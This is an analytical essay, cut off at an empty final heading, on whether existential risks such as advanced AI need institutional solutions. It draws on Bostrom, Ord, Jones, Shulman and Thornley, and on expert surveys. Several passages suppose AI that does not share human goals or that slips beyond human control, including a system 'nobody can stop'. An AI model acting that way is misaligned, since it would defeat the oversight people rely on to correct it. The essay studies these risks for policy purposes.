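# Whether existential risks such as advanced AI need institutional solutions, and what effective altruists have argued

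## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human control are the usual examples. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s over who can reduce such risks. One common answer is that governments must do it together, because individuals, charities and markets cannot.

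The claim that existential risks need institutional solutions has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, only better governments and global cooperation can reduce existential risk. In the weak form, public institutions are a necessary part of the solution, alongside technical research, private money and the caution of the people who build dangerous things.

Read literally, the strong form is false, because a researcher who finds a way to make AI systems more predictable lowers the risk a little without any legislation. Its defenders must mean that nothing else can lower the risk *enough*, so the dispute is about how much is enough. The weak form needs less support than one might expect. Because a single existential catastrophe is final, institutions would be necessary if private effort could not control one serious danger, even if it could deal with all the others.

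### Existential risk and deep uncertainty

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable. A genocide is local, but terminal for the people it destroys. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons is therefore not an existential risk, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

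Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, wrote the best-known book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*. This definition covers more than extinction. In an interview about the book, Ord gave Andy Fitch two examples in which people survive: a ruined planet on which they can never again be more than foragers, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. The second example complicates any case for powerful institutions, because a totalitarian world government would itself be an existential catastrophe.

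*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's scheme sets the bar too high and so demotes disasters that would cause mass suffering without ending the species. This is a fair complaint about moral attention, but the high bar is useful for thinking about institutions because it picks out the dangers from which nobody can learn by experience. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* contrasts these with car accidents, epidemics and the world wars, which societies learned to manage by living through them and changing their habits afterwards. Nobody would be left to do that after extinction, so any precautions have to come first. Bostrom added that institutions which grew out of experience with other risks may not be reliable for this kind, which is as much a reason to doubt existing regulators as to create new ones.

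Deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, means that nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities. An insurer who covers house fires can count past fires. Ord told Fitch that to pin down a danger with a 1 percent chance of happening, one might need at least a thousand opportunities with ten bad outcomes among them. There have been no existential catastrophes to count, so the figures people cite are judgements. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and Ord's estimate for the coming century is 1 in 6. Bostrom defends such numbers on the grounds that decisions have to rest on somebody's best guess anyway. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since ruled this out, but the test was still a gamble given what was known at the time.

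### Responses in order of compulsion

In this debate, an institution is a lasting set of rules with a body to apply them, such as a court, a regulator or a treaty organisation. An institutional solution reduces a risk by making or changing binding rules and public bodies, rather than through the separate choices of individuals or firms. A global public good is something that benefits everyone in the world, whether or not they paid for it. Deflecting an asteroid is an example, because it would save countries that contributed nothing as well as the country that built the rocket. Bostrom counts every reduction in existential risk as a global public good, and infers that markets may do too little to reduce that risk.

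The possible responses run from wholly voluntary to wholly binding:

1. Individuals give money to work on a risk, or take jobs in the field. Nobody makes them.
2. Customers, investors and insurers make carelessness expensive. Nobody orders a firm to be safe, but an unsafe firm loses money.
3. Companies announce limits on their own conduct in advance. They can also withdraw them.
4. A state sets rules and punishes those who break them, within its own borders.
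5. States bind one another by agreement, with or without inspectors to check compliance and penalties for those who cheat.

The boundary between the second and fourth steps is blurred. A firm that fears a lawsuit is responding to a price, but that price is set by a court, which is an institution. Anyone who expects lawsuits to keep developers careful therefore accepts a version of the weak claim, and the remaining disagreement is about which institutions are needed and how many.

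The absence of disaster is poor evidence that a lower step is enough, because a danger with a 1 percent chance of striking in any year still has about a 60 percent chance of not striking for fifty years. How people and companies act under pressure is better evidence. Evidence for relying on giving and careers would be a danger that privately funded work had reduced and that no careless newcomer could bring back. Market incentives would look sufficient if firms spent on safety in proportion to the harm they could do to strangers, including harm far too large for them ever to pay for. A company's pledge would be credible if the company kept it despite serious losses while a rival ignored the same limit. National law would be enough if the dangerous activity could take place only in a few countries and all of them policed it.

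It also matters how much damage one violator can do. Bostrom wrote that imperfectly enforceable regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could end everything if the danger is a microscopic robot that copies itself in the wild. When harm accumulates from many small contributions, average behaviour decides the outcome, so a measure that reaches most people may work. The outcome depends instead on the least careful party if one breach is enough, and that party is also the least likely to comply voluntarily. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of the strong form is about which of these patterns a given risk follows.

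### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and acts on the result. Ord, one of its founders, started at the first of the five steps. According to *Toby Ord*, the author page of his publisher, Hachette Book Group, he pledged 10 percent of his income for life to the most effective charities and founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members have pledged over $1.5 billion. The institutional claim is awkward for a movement with that starting point. If only governments can make the difference, a donation does little unless it changes what governments do. Effective altruists can accept this without giving up their method, since they can donate to policy research, and many later did accept it.

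Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Ord described it to Fitch as the idea that future people count no less than people alive now. He suggested, on democratic grounds, that future generations have official representatives, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords, because most of the people affected by today's government decisions cannot vote. Some are children, and many more do not yet exist. The claim that existential risks need institutional solutions does not depend on longtermism, since a catastrophe that would kill everyone now alive is worth preventing for that reason alone. Longtermism raises the stakes, though Bostrom noted that the amount depends on whether and how far one discounts future benefits. It does not settle who ought to act.

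### What Bostrom and Ord said about international action

In 2002, Bostrom gave two reasons for an international framework. The first was that everyone benefits from lower risk, so in fairness everyone should ideally share the burden of reducing it. The second was that many existential risks cannot be dealt with by action inside one country, or even inside most countries. If most states outlawed a destructive form of nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom) but a few less scrupulous states carried on with it, the gain in safety would be doubtful. The majority cannot simply pay the holdouts to join, because each has a reason to bargain for more, and a treaty can fail even though every state would be better off if all of them signed.

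Bostrom's next recommendation gets less attention. He wanted a powerful nation or a coalition to be ready, as a last resort, to act first against a country that went ahead with a technology likely to destroy everyone, using force if persuasion failed. He thought compensation for that country's people might be appropriate afterwards. His reason was that consensus among states is slow and often impossible, so agreement might not come in time. Such action is not an institutional solution as defined above, because a coalition that strikes on its own judgement applies no standing rule.

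Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom proposed much less. He thought some of the lesser risks called only for fairly cheap programmes: more money for mapping asteroids, a public watchdog to review hazardous physics experiments, and better monitoring of epidemics. Even the asteroid programme would eventually involve governments, since his method for diverting an asteroid is a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb. He also proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines, for instance, arrive before the weapons they guard against. Superintelligence was among the technologies he wanted early, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with the other risks. Overall, the paper supports the weak form of the claim, and comes close to the strong form only for technologies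 with which a single reckless party could cause an existential catastrophe.

Ord starts from a similar diagnosis in *The Precipice*, which opens with the claim that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. He then argues that poor coordination between countries limits what they spend on prevention, and that specialised global institutions would help. He developed the idea in a short essay for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The essay draws on a 2013 paper by Bostrom, among other works, and appeared in *A New Uncertainty Complex*, the first chapter of UNDP's *Human Development Report 2021/2022*.

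The essay's central term is existential security, which Ord uses for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping it low is the demanding part. Humanity has lasted about 3,000 centuries. If the risk per century were one in a thousand, the chance of lasting another 3,000 would be about 5 percent (0.999 to the power of 3,000). At one in a hundred thousand, it would be about 97 percent. Lowering the risk for a generation therefore achieves little on this timescale unless something keeps it down afterwards. Ord compares the immediate dangers to fires and says that humanity also needs the equivalent of fire brigades and fire-safety codes. He concludes that a large part of the answer has to come from international institutions.

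He lists what such an institution would need:

- skill in forecasting, so that it sees dangers while there is still time to avoid them;
- very high trust from the public and from elites in many countries, for which he takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible model;
- the ability to coordinate states when the burdens of safety fall on them unevenly;
- strong and lasting support, since states would have to give up some sovereignty.

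Ord concedes that the support does not exist now. He thinks new crises could change this quickly, as the Second World War led to the United Nations. He offers national constitutions as proof that constraints can last for hundreds of years.

Neither analogy supports Ord's case as strongly as he needs. An institution to prevent extinction has to exist before the catastrophe, whereas the United Nations was founded after one. Bostrom had ruled out waiting for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might itself end humanity. Ord's hope must therefore rest on smaller disasters that humanity survives but that frighten governments into acting. The constitutions have lasted for perhaps a thousandth of the time he has in mind. The need to keep risk low permanently also doesn't establish a need for international bodies, since a lasting defensive technology or a widely shared habit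 of caution could provide some of the same protection. The blog post *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* argues in reply to Ord that trust has to grow upwards from communities and that political elites cannot supply it. The post offers no evidence that communities can supply it on the necessary scale, but Ord's essay also says little about where the trust would come from.

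Ord has stated the claim in stronger and weaker forms. He told a seminar during the COVID-19 pandemic that "either we destroy ourselves or we build institutions to manage it", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). This is close to the strong form, but in the same answer he also insisted on ethics at the individual level. He told Fitch that managing existential risk will take significant institutional innovations, but that it remains to be seen which ones would help most. He added that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way. His considered position seems to be the weak form, in which he gives a large share of the work to international bodies but leaves their design open.

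### Why AI makes the question political

In 2002 Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways humanity could end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might be living. Ord later ranked AI first. He put the risk from AI that does not share human goals at 1 in 10 over the next century, more than all other existential risks combined.

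Most of the people building advanced AI work at private companies. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. If Ord is even roughly right, a handful of these companies are taking a risk on behalf of everyone else. In his interview with Ord, Fitch raised the question of who gets to decide which existential risks are worth taking. Engineers cannot settle that among themselves, because it concerns consent and authority as much as software.

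Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, though people could still affect how fast technologies arrived and in what order. He expected bans to be hardest to enforce on technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. A ban on dangerous AI models would therefore be easier to enforce if building one takes vast data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors could find, than if a small group could one day build one with ordinary equipment.

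## Why prevention is underfunded

Bostrom inferred that markets may do too little about existential risk because reducing it is a global public good. His inference depends on a gap between a safety measure's value to everyone and its value to whoever would have to pay for it. In *The economics of human extinction*, a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explains how this gap arises.

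### How the gap arises

Leigh calls any effort that makes extinction less likely mitigation (M). People deciding whether to do a little more of it compare the extra cost with the extra benefit to themselves, the marginal private benefit (MPB). The right amount for society depends on the marginal social benefit (MSB), which includes the benefit to everyone else. Leigh starts from the premise that MSB(M) > MPB(M), so people stop spending on mitigation while another dollar would still be worth it for humanity. The difference is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide.

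He then treats the probability of extinction as a function of dangerous capability (A) and defensive capacity (D). Risk rises with A and falls with D, so mitigation can limit A or increase D. For AI, A includes more powerful and autonomous models, better tools for cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. D includes research on making models do what people intend, testing before release, monitoring, and institutions willing to delay a release when there are warning signs.

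Leigh names five forces that widen the gap. One is that unborn people cannot vote, sue, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them. Standard economic practice also discounts the future, which gives their interests less weight. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives five centuries from now. Leigh accepts that this force operates only if people who might never exist have moral weight, which many philosophers deny.

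Countries also free-ride, enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A government that pays for safer laboratories or better AI safeguards lowers the risk everywhere, but its own taxpayers bear the whole cost.

Innovation tends to favour capability over defence, because a company can sell a more capable model, while much of the value of a safety technique goes to its rivals and to people who are not its customers. Some safety work pays for itself because customers want models that follow instructions, so underfunding is probably worst for dangers that no customer would notice in time. Defence has sometimes improved too, and Leigh mentions that astronomers and seismologists have become better at detecting asteroids and supervolcanoes.

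Governments may also misjudge the risk, because they have no past human extinctions to count. Leigh worries that official estimates will be too low. But with so little evidence, estimates can just as easily be too high, so this problem doesn't by itself show that governments spend too little.

Finally, prevention wins few votes. A government that keeps dangerous genetic sequences from people who would misuse them has no visible result to show voters, as it would after a rescue. Voters also have little reason to study the subject, since no single voter can change the outcome. Leigh's best evidence is COVID-19. Despite the warning from earlier outbreaks of SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. Inattention and weak political reward explain that failure better than free-riding between countries does, because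 a national stock of masks mainly protects the country that bought it.

### Jones's estimate of what AI safety is worth

These forces explain why the gap exists but not how large it is. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what it would be worth paying to reduce that risk if we gave no weight to future generations.

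He relies on the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use figures of around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person.

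How much of that sum is worth spending depends on how much safety it buys. Jones's baseline assumptions are:

- With no spending, there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Money can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and only people now alive count.

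On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
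| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

Jones also gives a rough test of whether to spend anything. In ten years, after discounting, an average American's remaining life will be worth about 120 times a year's consumption. If the initial risk is 1 percent and half of it can be removed, removing that half is worth 0.5 percent of 120, or 60 percent of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies this by the ten years available and by one half, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. The result is 3, and any result above 1 justifies some spending. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

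Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and the share of it that spending could remove from none to all. The best level of spending on AI safety averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. (Leigh mistakes this average for Jones's baseline, quoting it as above 8 percent.) Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65.1 percent of the runs, spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent, and an amount in between was best in fewer than 2 percent. These shares reflect the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the odds that he is right. In his model, AI safety is nearly always worth either a great deal of money or none. Which one depends mostly on how large the risk is and whether money can reduce it, and nobody has measured how far money can reduce it.

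One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020. Even if that spending had since grown a thousandfold, it would be at most about a sixth of the $310 billion.

Jones compares his figures with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He admits there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison is also weak because much of the loss came from individuals who cut back their own activity, and staying at home made them less likely to catch the virus. The pandemic therefore shows what people will give up when they can protect themselves individually, which they cannot do against extinction.

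Jones's model has a single representative person who both pays for safety and benefits from it, so free-riding cannot occur. The model estimates what safety is worth to a society that acts as one, but does not address who would pay. However, Jones says that AI companies impose huge externalities on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

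### One country's share of the benefit

Suppose a programme would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Its value to any group that might pay for it is the number of people in the group, times the value of a statistical life, times 0.001.

| Whose lives count | People | Value per life | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | $10 million | $10,000 |
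| A company's owners and staff | 10,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| The United States | 330 million | $10 million | $3.3 trillion |
| The world, with lower values outside the US | 8 billion | $10 million in the US, $2 million elsewhere | $18.6 trillion |
| The world, with equal values | 8 billion | $10 million | $80 trillion |

The two figures for the world differ because the value of a statistical life depends on what people can pay, and someone who earns $2,000 a year cannot pay $10,000 for a little more safety. The $2 million is a rough allowance for lower incomes. Anyone who thinks lives should count equally will prefer the last row. A US government that considers only its own citizens ignores about 82 percent of the benefit on the lower estimate and about 96 percent on the higher one.

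The same arithmetic also explains why someone might create risk. Suppose an entrepreneur expects to make $1 billion by releasing a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. At the government's valuation of a life, his own share of the expected loss is $10,000. Even if he valued his life a thousand times as highly, his share would be $10 million, far less than he expects to make.

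Unlike the entrepreneur, the United States would gain by going ahead alone. A programme that cost $1 trillion would return more than three times its cost to Americans even if no other country contributed. The government might still delay in the hope that others would help to pay. National self-interest is insufficient only for programmes that cost more than $3.3 trillion but less than their benefit to the world. A small country has far more reason to wait for others, because one with 5 million people, equally rich per person, would value the same reduction in risk at $50 billion.

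### Shulman and Thornley's case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A cautious government analyst would calculate smaller sums than those in the table. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman, then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley do the calculation with inputs deliberately unfavourable to their own conclusion. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9.

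In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade saves at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion. They estimate that their recommended programmes would cost less than $400 billion, so the programmes pass a cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. With the inputs they consider most reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

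The argument is weakest in its estimate of how much the programmes would reduce the risk. That estimate rests on the two researchers' judgement that in at least one in a thousand of the ways the decade might go, the programmes would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. On their cautious inputs, the programmes break even if they lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. This is a small share of the total risk the researchers derive from Ord's figures, 1.85 percent over the decade. If the true risk were a tenth of that, the programmes would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

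Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending, almost $300 billion of it for pandemics: vaccines, protective equipment, and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They can defend this part without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic programmes would cost.

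There is no such record for AI, but the AI programmes are cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for research on AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, this spending would break even if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. It is hard to be confident that a decade of well-funded research would achieve less.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation is good evidence for larger safety budgets, but it does not show that governments should slow AI down. The $10 billion pays for researchers, whereas the main loss from delay would be everything that people would have gained from AI in the meantime, such as earlier cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley do not estimate that loss. They list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that a policy devoted to the far future would place on people alive today, because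 it could deprive them of goods and medicines. Whether regulation passes the same test as safety spending depends on how much it delays AI and how much risk it removes.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they advise longtermists not to base government policy on it. If the loss of future generations would be an overwhelming moral disaster, then tiny reductions in existential risk would justify extreme sacrifices now, and voters would reject a government that demanded them. They think longtermists would lose little by following this advice, because the best measures against existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures add less. They imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1 percent. Halving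 either chance reduces the combined risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend on these projects what citizens are willing to give out of moral concern. Five dollars per American would come to $1.65 billion a year.

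### If national self-interest is enough

If Shulman and Thornley are right, the US government is neglecting its own citizens as well as the rest of the world. That failure would be political. Free-riding between countries cannot explain it, because the programmes would be worth buying even if every other country free-rode. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people find it hard to grasp the likelihood and scale of a global catastrophe, and that politicians gain little by acting on dangers that few voters have heard of. They also see a public-good problem within the country, because many people would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who works for one bears a large share of the burden and gets a small share of the benefit.

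A national government exists partly to solve problems of that kind, since it can tax everyone who benefits and needs no treaty to do so. One precedent is the American programme for tracking asteroids and comets, which Shulman cites as a success in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021).

Officials may also have considered the danger and judged it far smaller than Ord does. In that case, low spending reflects a disagreement about facts, and better political incentives would not change it. Budgets alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

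This weakens the strong form of the institutional claim. Much of the useful spending needs no cooperation between countries, and some may not need a government. The AI research in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost up to $1 billion a year, which a few very rich donors could supply. The pandemic programmes would cost about $30 billion a year, and realistically only a state could pay for them.

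National self-interest still has limits as a reason to fund prevention. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the bill. A country can also pay for its own defenses much more easily than it can restrain dangerous capabilities abroad, and its spending may achieve little if the danger comes from the least careful developer anywhere.

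### Whether this is a tragedy of the commons

People often call this problem a tragedy of the commons. In the classic case, herders share a pasture. Each gains the full value of an extra cow while they all share the damage to the grass, so they overgraze the pasture and ruin it. The grass is rivalrous, meaning that one cow cannot eat what another has already eaten. The usual remedy is to give the pasture an owner or to limit how many cows each herder may keep.

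Safety from extinction is like the light from a lighthouse. One ship's use of the light leaves just as much for the others, and the keeper cannot hide it from ships that haven't paid. The difficulty is getting the lighthouse built, and the usual remedy is to pay for it from taxes. Private ownership could not solve the problem of preventing extinction, because the owner could not exclude people who didn't pay.

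Risky behaviour is better described as a commons problem. If a society will tolerate only so much total danger, each developer that takes a risk leaves less of that allowance for the others. In Leigh's terms, too little defensive capacity is a public-good problem, while too much dangerous capability is closer to overgrazing. The remedies differ because money can build defences, but only limits can hold back capability. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) treat the usefulness of the public-good label as an open question and look for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

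The comparison with a pasture also fails because herders can see the grass getting thinner, and communities have learned from such experience to set limits. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) proposes a different name for dangers that do not allow this in *The tragedy of the uncommons*. He argues that people neglect rare catastrophes because they misperceive them. They overlook dangers they can't recall an example of, and their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. The public often worries more than experts do about familiar hazards, but Wiener expects it to worry less than experts do about rare catastrophes.

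His diagnosis fits the American case better than the tragedy of the commons does, if prevention would pay for itself nationally. It also suggests a different first step, which is to analyze carefully which dangers deserve money and whether a precaution against one would make another worse. Limits on AI capability are harder to agree on than limits on grazing for the same reason. Herders who disagree about how many cows a pasture can support can watch the grass, but AI developers who disagree about the risk of extinction have no such test. Those who think the risk is negligible will see a limit as holding them back for no benefit.

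## What deep uncertainty does to the argument

Nobody can test how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and the many estimates range from far below 1 percent to near certainty. Both sides of the dispute about institutions cite this range. Supporters of binding rules think a danger with no known upper limit calls for precaution, while opponents think governments should not restrict an industry based on guesses.

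### How far the estimates differ

The most often quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The team randomly assigned each of them one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

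| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The probability that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so it cannot be more probable than all of those ways combined. Yet the median estimate for losing control was twice as high. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which asking college graduates about existential risk from AI in two different ways produced answers nearly a million times apart. The lower answers came from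 people who had seen the odds of other rare events.

About 15 percent of the researchers the team contacted took part in the survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, at least 95 percent of respondents answered some version of the extinction questions, so the common complaint that only a handful did is mistaken.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, which suggests a smaller shift in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent once just over half of them answer 10 or more. Across the three wordings, 51 percent did. The sample probably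 includes too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at these venues.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over months or a few years, think extinction from AI is much less likely than AI experts do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of it happening this century near 3 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and barely converged, so neither group's estimate can be explained by not having heard the other's arguments.

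General optimism doesn't explain the gap either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a newer panel made in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62 percent. If the same pattern held in 2022, the two groups disagreed mainly about whether serious harm could escalate to human extinction.

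The 2026 panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The experts' median estimate of the chance of this happening by 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid.

Individuals' figures vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 percent, but also that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

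Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers put a version of AI Impacts' question to people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. Close agreement among estimates can also mislead. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models the same question, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' training data probably contain the published surveys of human experts, so their answers add little independent evidence.

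Some estimates also contain a hidden assumption about what institutions will do. Several forecasters on the 2026 panel thought AI was unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity because smaller disasters would first prompt governments to impose protective rules, so their low estimates are not evidence that such rules are unnecessary. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

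### Why ignorance can favour action

Expected value is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Anyone who decides this way and is unsure of a probability has to use the average of the candidate estimates. Suppose someone gives equal weight to estimates of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The average is about 2.8 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the highest estimate. So when estimates differ by factors of ten, the most pessimistic ones pull the average up, unless there is good reason to give them very little weight.

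Irreversibility, which Bostrom stressed, is a second reason. A government can usually reverse a decision to delay a technology, but not an extinction. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh says that some of the gravest dangers may be ones nobody has thought of, just as nobody a century ago worried about nuclear weapons. He compares advanced AI to a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it. He also cites work by the economists Growiec and Prettner in which, on some assumptions, people would prefer not to build such a technology at all.

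Both arguments also apply to the precautions. The death of a patient waiting for a treatment that AI would have discovered cannot be undone, and a powerful agency may outlive the reasons for creating it. If someone fears that a global regulator could become a permanent tyranny, but is unsure how likely that is, averaging over the possible probabilities raises their estimate of that risk too. Uncertainty is a reason to act only when the action is easier to reverse than the disaster it is meant to prevent.

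The economist Martin Weitzman gave the most ambitious argument of this kind, his "dismal theorem", in a 2009 paper on climate change. It concerns risks with fat tails, where extreme events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose that each tenfold increase in damage makes a disaster only five times less likely. Disasters of each size then add twice as much to the expected damage as disasters a tenth as large, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase made a disaster a hundred times less likely, the total would be finite and the worst cases would add little to it.

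Weitzman showed that ignorance can itself produce fat tails. Few extreme events have been observed, so nobody knows how fast their probability falls as they get worse, and an estimate that accounts for this uncertainty has to leave extra probability on the extremes. He combined this with a standard economic assumption, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. The expected benefit of setting aside a dollar against disaster then becomes infinite. Weitzman thought economists would have to put some finite value on losing civilisation, and that their advice would then depend heavily on a value they had little means of measuring. He did not think society should spend everything on prevention.

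William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tails are very fat, people are extremely averse to the worst outcomes, and society cannot learn about the danger and act in time. The infinite value is hard to reconcile with everyday behaviour, since people accept small risks of death for modest gains. It also disappears if only people now alive count, because there are finitely many of them and Jones's valuation gives each life a finite value.

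Nordhaus's third condition matters most for AI. The climate changes over decades, so governments can tighten their policies as measurements come in. They might be able to do the same with AI if dangerous systems cause smaller disasters first, as some of the forecasters expect, but not if the first clear sign of danger is a system that nobody can stop. Even without assuming infinite values, a government that doesn't know which to expect would gain a great deal from anything that makes early warnings more likely.

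### Whether such numbers can guide policy

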